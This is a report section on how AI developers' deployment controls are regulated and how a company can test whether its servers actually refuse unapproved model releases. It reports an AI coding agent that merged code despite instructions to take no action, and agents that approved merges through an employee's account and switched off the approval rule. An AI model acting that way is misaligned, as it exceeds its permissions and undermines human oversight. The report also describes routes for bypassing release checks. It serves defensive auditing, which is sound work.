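Many of these entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-3(2), for example, the organisation chooses which commands need two people's approval. A company that required two approvals to delete backups but not to release models could truthfully report that it had adopted dual authorisation, so readers need to see the completed blanks to know which actions the control covers.

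When a company depends on another firm's systems, the PCAOB lets the company's auditor use a report from that firm's own auditor. A report that describes the controls without testing them provides no evidence that they work. If the report includes tests, the company's auditor still has to check which controls were tested and what period the tests covered. Security certifications such as Anthropic's are likewise useful evidence only for the controls that the assessor tested.

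### Europe's "adequate level of cybersecurity"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Developers can also show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

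On security, the Code mainly requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the machines they run on, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code also covers insider risks. It is unclear from the word "adequate" whether software must enforce a rule or whether developers may rely on staff to follow it.

The Code narrows the choice somewhat. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless a developer can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe controls that software enforces, so a regulator could argue that a written policy falls short of that standard. A developer could reply that few companies have Google's infrastructure and that the word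 "often" allows exceptions.

An appendix to the chapter is more specific about access to unreleased weights. It calls for explicit authorisation of the people and programs that need access, backed by multi-factor authentication, and for regular audits of who has it. Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. This comes close to requiring enforcement by software, but it covers only reading the weights. Under the Code, developers deciding whether to release a model should assess whether the risk is acceptable, but they don't need a server to check the result.

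The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. That month it requested information about security practices. Written answers to such requests consist of the developer's statements and documents, the same kinds of evidence that looked identical at companies A and B. Access to a model would not help much either, because officials could test how the model behaves without learning whether the developer's servers would refuse an unapproved version. To find that out, they would need a demonstration on the deployment system.

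### State laws and the company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with this law.

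The law thus requires a developer to document its practices and follow them. A developer has to make its servers reject unreviewed models if it writes that they do, but it can comply with a committee if it writes that a committee reviews each model. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives developers some reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

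SB 53 mentions insiders, but developers describe their own approach, so a framework that excludes some insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 does, may still comply. The law's cybersecurity item concerns weights, not system prompts. It would not cover an unreviewed edit like the ones to Grok's prompt, though another part of a developer's framework might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for "documented technical and organizational protocols". Both controls enforced by software and controls that depend on staff could satisfy that wording, provided they were documented. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

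Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These could matter more than the wording of any framework, because an auditor can try an action that the framework forbids, but that depends on what the auditor has to establish. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework could approve a release rule after reading the policy and 25 sign-offs. To find out whether software enforces the rule, the auditor would have to try releasing a model without a sign-off.

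### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's report quotes the phrase "robust internal control". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

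The accord takes the term "internal control" from financial auditing, where it has always covered more than software. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a well-run committee. The external auditor and the board committee could still help in a case like OpenAI's, where the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had approved.

How much the auditor learns will depend on access. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor whose client restricts the scope of the work has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion, and investors notice when either happens. Companies that signed the accord could refuse to let an auditor try to deploy an unapproved model. Unless AI auditors adopt a rule like the PCAOB's, they could still publish a favourable report based on interviews and documents.

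## How an organisation can test its own controls

A company's own security team can try to release an unapproved model to test whether the servers would block it, without waiting for an outside auditor. This takes some care, because if the control doesn't work, the model will be released.

### Before the first attempt

The testers need written permission from whoever runs the production service, since an unannounced attempt to replace a model's weights looks like an attack. The permission should name the testers, the dates and the systems they may touch. A manager of the staff who respond to alerts should know about the test and be able to stop it. The staff on duty shouldn't be told, or the test won't show whether they would react to a real attack.

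Tests should use a harmless stand-in instead of a real model. It could be a tiny model that answers every question with its version number, so anyone can see whether it is running. To test attempts to read weights, the team can store a large file of random numbers in the same place as the real weights, with the same permissions.

The team also writes down how to undo each attempt and tests that procedure beforehand. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) warns that deliberately causing faults in a live system can corrupt data, degrade the service and lose money. Causing such faults to see whether a system copes is called chaos engineering. According to *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020), its practitioners state in advance what they expect to happen, imitate real events, work on the production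 system, repeat the experiments automatically and keep side effects small.

Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues are more cautious. Their chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, in a book on security and reliability, recommends a separate test environment with its own credentials. That is safer, but the test environment may have different permissions from the live system, and the live permissions are what the team wants to test. A reasonable compromise is to make every attempt in the test environment first, then repeat each one on the live system with the stand-in, at an address that no customer uses.

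### Listing the actions and the routes

The team lists every action that changes what users get, such as replacing the weights or editing the system prompt, and also lists reading the weights. For each action, it lists every way someone could perform it. *Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues), another chapter of the Google book, advises looking for every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as editing the deployment pipeline's settings directly or logging in to a machine to type commands.

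They also recommend putting the check at a choke point, which every deployment request has to pass through. In Kubernetes this could be the central controller, but only if the other machines accept requests from nowhere else. The list of routes should therefore also include sending a request straight to a machine.

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason not to build the list from logs of what staff usually do. The researchers' software compares which requests a system allows before and after somebody changes its settings. They took the settings and data of five real systems, changed access rules at random, and counted how many of the changes the software detected.

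When the software replayed old requests from the logs, it found 80% of the changes on part of Wikipedia, where the logs covered 18 years. On a company's web proxy, with 1.4 days of logs, it found none of the 4,861 changes. When it tried every combination of user, file and action, it found every change on all five systems. Forbidden actions are probably even rarer in logs than the ordinary requests in this experiment, so a team testing them has more reason to try every combination. Trying every combination still requires complete lists, because the software can't test a route that isn't listed.

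### Thirty-six attempts

Suppose a company has three roles (researcher, release engineer and administrator). Its security team chooses four actions and three routes: the web console, the programming interface (API), and direct access to the storage that holds the files. Testing every action by every route in each role takes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 attempts. Nobody has approved any of them, so the software should refuse them all.

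| Action | Console | API | Direct write or read in storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace weights | Refuses all three roles | Refuses all three roles | Refuses all three roles |
| Edit the system prompt | Administrator succeeds, with an alert | Administrator succeeds, with an alert | Release engineer and administrator succeed silently |
| Switch off a classifier | Administrator succeeds, with an alert | Administrator succeeds, with an alert | Refuses all three roles |
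| Read weights | Refuses all three roles | Refuses all three roles | Researcher succeeds silently |

The software refuses 29 attempts, 4 succeed with an alert and 3 succeed silently. The company could report that it blocks 81% of forbidden actions, but that figure depends on which combinations the team chose to test and doesn't measure the chance of stopping someone. If the team added a fourth route on which the software refused every attempt, the score would rise to 41 out of 48, or 85%, but the same three attempts would still succeed silently. Any one of them is enough for an insider, or for a hurried engineer who has found that writing to storage is quicker.

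The 3 silent successes matter more than the other 33 results because nothing would prompt anyone to fix them. The same actions may also have happened before the test. The team should search the storage logs for earlier reads and writes, starting with reads of the weights, which it can't undo. If storage keeps no such logs, the company can't find out what it has already lost and should turn on logging the same day.

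How serious the 4 successes with an alert are depends on how quickly someone acts. The company may accept them if the staff on duty restore the classifier within five minutes, but they are no better than the silent successes if the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.

Barrett and colleagues describe essentially the same method. A team writes down what a person in each job needs to do, lists actions that person might attempt and the expected result of each, and then compares the expected results with the actual ones. The list includes actions that should succeed, which are easy to leave out.

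Suppose the server returns an error when the release engineer tries to replace the weights without approval. The missing approval may have caused the error, or the engineer may have mistyped the model's name or let a login expire. The team repeats the attempt with a valid approval and changes nothing else. If the release now works, the missing approval caused the first error. If it still fails, the test hasn't shown that the server checks for approval, and the server may be blocking approved releases too.

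The testers should also check what is running instead of trusting the message on the screen. OpenSSF's signing tool once reported that verification had passed when it had failed, and a server could also show an error after making the change. Testers can tell from the stand-in model's answers which version users would get.

### The same task for an expert and a newcomer

The 36 attempts show what happens when somebody deliberately breaks a rule, but many people who break a rule don't know it exists. This may have happened with xAI's new employee in February 2025. To test for it, the team gives two people the same task and permissions. One knows the release rules, while the other has just joined and doesn't know them. The task might be "make version 7 of the stand-in model available by this afternoon", and nobody mentions a sign-off to either person.

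The Center for Internet Security's *The Chaos Experiment* recommends that security experiments in general have a control group and an experimental group. In this test, the experienced colleague is the control group, and the two people should differ only in what they know.

| Experienced colleague | Newcomer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets a sign-off, then releases | Releases without one | The control depends on knowledge |
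| Gets a sign-off, then releases | Meets an error, reads it, gets a sign-off | Software enforces the rule, and the error message explains it |
| Gets a sign-off, then releases | Asks a colleague, then gets a sign-off | Unclear, because the newcomer never tried without one |
| Releases without a sign-off | Releases without a sign-off | The rule exists only on paper |

The organisation should compare whether an unapproved version ran, not whether the person finished the task. If a newcomer gives up because he can't find the right command, that isn't evidence that anything would have stopped him.

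If one new employee releases an unapproved model, the team knows that the software allows it. The team learns very little if that person doesn't, so it should test several people and ask each how they learned that models need approval. It should also promise beforehand that nobody will get into trouble, because otherwise new staff will learn to hide mistakes.

Companies that use AI agents can run the comparison cheaply, by starting two agents with the same credentials and giving only one of them the file of rules. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes what can go wrong at Bashi AI, a London startup where he leads a team of three engineers, including himself, whose coding agents work through staff accounts. In August 2026 an agent with instructions to do research and take no action merged two changes into the company's code. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents.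 Three had a technical mechanism behind them, seven partly did, and 35 were instructions only, which an agent would see only if somebody gave it the file. (A model helped to classify the corrections, and no second person repeated the classification.)

The August agent acted against its instruction. A test that compares two agents might therefore find no difference, because both could break the rule. Such a test is also weak evidence of how human newcomers behave.

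### Comparing what runs with what somebody approved

Attempts test only the listed routes. To find releases made by other routes, the team compares everything running with the approval records.

Like a careful auditor, it starts from what the machines are running, not from the registry. The bill for computing time is a useful second source, because an unlisted model still costs money to run. For each deployment the team computes a digest of the weights, the assembled system prompt and the classifier settings, and looks for an approval of exactly that combination. Suppose the invented company has 150 running deployments:

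| Result | Deployments | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digest matches an approval | 141 | Check that the approval came before the release and that nobody has withdrawn it |
| No match, but a logged override | 5 | Read the justification, confirm that the emergency is over, and replace with an approved version by a set date |
| No match and no explanation | 4 | Treat as a security incident |

The 4 unexplained deployments may be harmless. Somebody may have lost an approval record, or the digest may have changed because the prompt contains today's date. Until the team knows, it should keep the logs and a copy of the files, restore an approved version wherever users could be affected, and find out who started each deployment and how. It shouldn't approve the deployments afterwards just to make the numbers match. If a deployment used a route missing from the list, the team should add that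 route and make the test attempts for it.

A single digest can also match many different builds or deployments. Google's deployment check once looked up build records in a database by digest, and many different builds had produced an empty file, so their records shared a digest. Spradlin and colleagues report that when the check failed for such a file, the engineer could learn only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. A model company would have a similar problem if it took digests of weights alone, because deployments with the same weights but different prompts would all match one approval.

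Manji did this kind of reconciliation for code, using GitHub's records for 786 merged changes and excluding routine updates by a bot. A change passed if, before the merge, someone other than the author had approved the exact final version and the required tests had succeeded on that version.

Until 27 September 2026, administrators could skip the approval, and only 103 of 391 merges (26%) passed. Over the next five days, the team applied the approval rule but switched it off for some merges, and 41 of 59 passed. From 3 October the rule stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main version of the code passed. The difference is large, but the company did not run this as an experiment, and other things changed as well.

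The reconciliation also found failures that the settings page would not have shown. A script had recorded four merges as passing their tests, although three had failed and the fourth had not started any test. The script had read a summary status instead of the result for the required test. On another day, an agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds into working branches (side copies of the code), which the company had intentionally exempted from the rule. Six of the changes had no valid approval or finished test at the time, but the combined change later passed the full check.

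However, for 71 of the 263 successful merges (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. A perfect reconciliation score therefore can't show that a person made any of the decisions. The invented company should add a fourth role to its matrix, an AI agent working through an employee's account, and have the agent try to approve a release.

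### Testing the gate itself

So far the team has tested whether people can bypass the check. It also needs to test whether they can change the check, and what happens when the check fails.

To test the policy, someone in each role tries to edit the rule, the list of approvers and the membership of the roles. The tests should include very brief changes. On 29 September a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. A daily inspection of the settings would almost certainly have missed it. The team can do the same with the stand-in and see whether anyone receives an alert. According to Manji, agents issued every such change he found in their records, because the account they used for approvals could also switch off the rule. He recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people change the protection.

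The team then shuts down the approval service in the test copy and requests a release. Spradlin and colleagues say that a company often has to let requests through in this situation to keep a service available, especially when the check is new. Refusing is usually better for model releases, because the old version keeps answering users while engineers repair the approval service. However, the team should confirm that staff can still withdraw a harmful model when the approval service is down.

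If the company does let requests through, it has to find those releases afterwards. Google Cloud sells a feature that logs running containers that break the current policy. It is similar to Google's own daily verification.

The team can easily check whether former employees still have access by comparing the personnel department's list of people who left in the past year with the current holders of roles and keys. It can also create an account for a fictitious employee, put it through the normal leaving procedure, and try the old password and key the next morning.

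Programs also keep permissions they don't need, and they have no leaving date to prompt a review. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions that developers had granted to cloud applications with those the applications needed. It found that 18.8% of the applications had an unnecessary ability to gain further privileges. At an AI company, a forgotten test program with this ability could perhaps give itself access to the model weights.

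To test the emergency override, someone uses it on the stand-in without warning the staff on duty, and the team measures how long it takes for someone outside the service's own team to ask why. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular tests for another reason, to make sure the override works when engineers need it.

How often staff use the override matters as much as whether it raises an alert. Hospitals let staff open a patient's record in an emergency without the usual authorisation. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of one hospital system and found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, for checking it for misuse to be feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*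 cites Norwegian figures, possibly from the same logs, in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way and about 45% of all users did so.

An alert on every use would not have helped those hospitals much. A model company can avoid the same result by counting overrides each month and asking staff why they needed them. Rostad and Edsberg found that the few informative reasons people gave showed where the ordinary rules needed changing. Google's engineers justify each sensitive access with a ticket number instead of free text, so a program can check whether the access fits the ticket.

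The last test checks whether an approver will refuse a request from someone senior. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or senior colleague, and that an approval system has little value if people can't say no. With the chief executive's agreement, the team could send an approver a request in the chief executive's name without the required test results. Given press reports about OpenAI's safety board, this may be the most revealing test, but staff will come to expect it if the company uses it often.

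### Repeating the tests after every change

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, and even a small change afterwards can matter. In one configuration that Xiang and colleagues examined, an administrator added two database files to a website and wrote a rule to block public access to them. The rule covered names ending in ".sql", but one file ended in ".sql.gz", so anyone could download it, along with the administrators' account details.

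A required test can change while the setting that requires it stays the same. On 7 October Bashi AI split its required test into several parallel jobs and kept the old name for the final step, so the settings page still listed the same required test. The company appears to have done this correctly, but anyone who checked only the name would have missed a mistake.

The attempts should therefore run automatically before any change to the policy, the roles, the storage permissions or the pipeline takes effect, and every night in case someone has made a change by another route. This needn't take long. Xiang and colleagues tested every combination in less than ten minutes on four of their five systems, and in 1.2 hours on the fifth, which was part of Wikipedia. A person still has to run the comparison with newcomers, perhaps twice a year.

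An automatic check can also run reliably but test the wrong thing. Prowler, a tool that inspects cloud accounts for security problems, has a check on SageMaker's model registry that passes if the registry contains at least one approved model. A pass shows that somebody has used the registry, but a company could pass while serving many models that nobody approved.

The team can check whether its tests would notice a real fault by adding one on purpose. Researchers call this mutation testing, and *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes its use on access rules. A program makes many slightly faulty copies of a policy, and the researchers count how many the tests catch. The invented company could delete the sign-off condition in its test copy and rerun the 36 attempts. If the results don't change, the attempts never tested that condition.

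A team testing its controls for the first time will probably find that some fail. On Software Engineering Radio's *Episode 453 Aaron Rinehart on Security Chaos Engineering* (2021), Rinehart said he had yet to see such an experiment succeed the first time, though he advocates the method and gave no figures. The published rates come from websites, cloud applications, hospitals and one startup's code. None of these studies tested whether someone could release an unapproved AI model, so their rates can't be assumed to be typical of AI companies.

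### What enforcement costs

Engineers' usual objection is delay. Before the team at Bashi AI worked under the rule, the median time from proposing a change to merging it was 1 hour. Afterwards, it was 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't blame the rule for the longer wait, because over the same period the number of merges per week nearly tripled and the company changed its tests and cleared a backlog. The software check itself normally adds little delay, but Google's missed its 100-millisecond target by several orders of magnitude when it had to search hundreds of thousands of records.

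Repeated approvals also give reviewers practice in approving without reading. As the company intended, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because someone had changed the code after the review. In 29 of those cases, the later commit had only brought the branch up to date with the main code. One engineer said that approving again after such an update took "close to zero effort". Cancelling the approval is still the safe choice, but a model company could avoid some repeated approvals by cancelling a sign-off only when the digest of the weights, prompt or classifier settings changes.

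False refusals frustrate people more. In an early version of Google's system, the upload of a build record could fail without any message. The check would later reject a good program, and the engineers had no idea why. Spradlin and colleagues now require error messages to include the cause and the fix, and they gave up a more flexible policy language because it couldn't produce such messages. Too much detail can help an attacker work out the rules, so Barrett and colleagues suggest giving callers with few privileges a refusal with no explanation, and others a code that the security team can look up.

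The tests also raise false alarms. Xiang and colleagues reported 135 apparent vulnerabilities to the people who maintained the configurations. The maintainers confirmed 54 and rejected 8, some because they had left the data open on purpose. That is a good ratio, but it covers only the reports that maintainers answered. The software also flagged 706 less dangerous changes across 193 configurations, and somebody would have to decide which of those mattered.

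People who can't get their work done through the official route will look for another. Barrett and colleagues expect that staff who have no proper place to run tests will bypass the controls and run them in production. So a company that stops researchers from loading unreviewed models on its production servers has to give them other machines where they can load them. The company can tell whether staff have begun to avoid the check from the monthly count of overrides and the storage writes that turn up in reconciliation.

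A three-person company can't staff a separate release department, but Bashi AI enforced its rule with three engineers, using features that GitHub already offers. Still, 27% of merges relied on an agent's approval, which suggests that a second person to review changes was hard to find. A small company can begin by testing the actions it can't undo. In the invented example, reading the weights accounts for only 9 of the 36 attempts, and one person could probably make those 9 in an afternoon. A startup that only adapts a freely available model has little to fear from theft of the original weights and could start with the system prompt instead.

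Most companies will want to run a new check in audit mode first, as Google's services do. For each logged violation, the team decides whether blocking it would have been right. If so, they tell the model's owners, and if not, they fix the rule. The company should set a date for blocking to begin before the audit starts, because audit mode inconveniences nobody and could easily last for years.

The company also doesn't have to block everything at once. Lees and Chuvakin suggest first requiring a signature from the official build system and adding other conditions later. They also recommend writing a policy for a whole part of the organisation rather than for named projects, so it covers new projects from their first day. For models, the company could start by blocking unapproved weights and keep prompt changes in audit mode until the false refusals stop. On the day it switches to blocking,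 the team should run the whole matrix again, because a single server still in audit mode would start the stand-in without an approval.
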